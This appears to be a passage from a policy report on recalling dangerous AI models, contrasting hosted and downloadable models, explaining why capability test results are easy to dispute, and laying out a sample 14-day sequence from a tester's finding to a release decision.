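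A model that runs on the developer's servers is easier to recall than a physical product, because the developer can change every user's version at once without having to find buyers or persuade them to return anything.

Downloadable models are hard to recall. Someone who owns a dangerous treadmill wants it repaired, but a criminal who has downloaded a model that can break into company networks wants to keep it as it is. Unlike contaminated food, which gets eaten or thrown away, a model's weights last indefinitely and can be copied again. A recall notice might even draw attention to what the model can do. For these models, the remedies in the agreement have to take effect before the developer publishes the weights.

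Evidence that a model is unsafe is also easier to dispute than evidence that food is contaminated. Food inspectors have standard tests for salmonella, which is never wanted in food. Testers still disagree about how to measure a model's hacking skill, and the same skill that makes the model dangerous is a reason to buy it. An AI developer therefore often has a reasonable reply to a test result, while a food company has little to say when a good laboratory finds contamination. This is a good reason to include a dispute panel in the agreement, although most recall systems manage without one.

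### A sample sequence

Suppose the official's agreement includes all eight clauses and a 14-day wait. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the developer had planned to launch on day 10.

| Day | Who is responsible | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lead tester | Sends the developer the written result, with the version tested and the threshold it crossed; the wait begins |
| 1 | Official at the testing centre | Notifies CISA and any other agency named in the agreement |
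| 2 | Developer's head of safety | Confirms which version the company plans to launch, and proposes a response from the agreed list |
| 2–5 | Second test team | Repeats the key test on that version, with safeguards on and off |
| 5 | Official and head of safety | Agree on the response, or send the dispute to the panel |
| 5–10 | Developer's engineers | Repair the safeguards and prepare access for vetted users |
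| 10 | Dispute panel | Rules on any dispute by the end of the day |
| 10–13 | Original testers | Retest the repaired model with the old attack and new ones |
| 14 | Developer's chief executive | Signs a decision to release, restrict or delay the model, and sends the reasons to the official and the board |
| 21 | Testing centre | Publishes a summary of the finding and the response |

If the repair passes the retest, vetted defenders get the model on day 14, and everyone else might get it two weeks later. That would delay the general launch by 18 days and cost the developer about $250 million, on the assumptions used for the 14-day wait. If the repair fails, nobody outside the company gets the model until a new repair passes. The agreement could let this delay run until, say, day 42. After that, holding the model back would require either the developer's consent or a legal order.

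If the developer plans to publish the weights, limiting release to vetted users won't work, because any of those users could pass on a copy. The developer would have to keep the weights private until the model passed the retest. Before then, the testers should fine-tune the model to see whether the safeguards survive.

Both sides should rehearse the sequence with an invented finding before they need it. It is easier for an official to learn during a rehearsal that the developer's head of safety has changed jobs than on day 2 of a real case.
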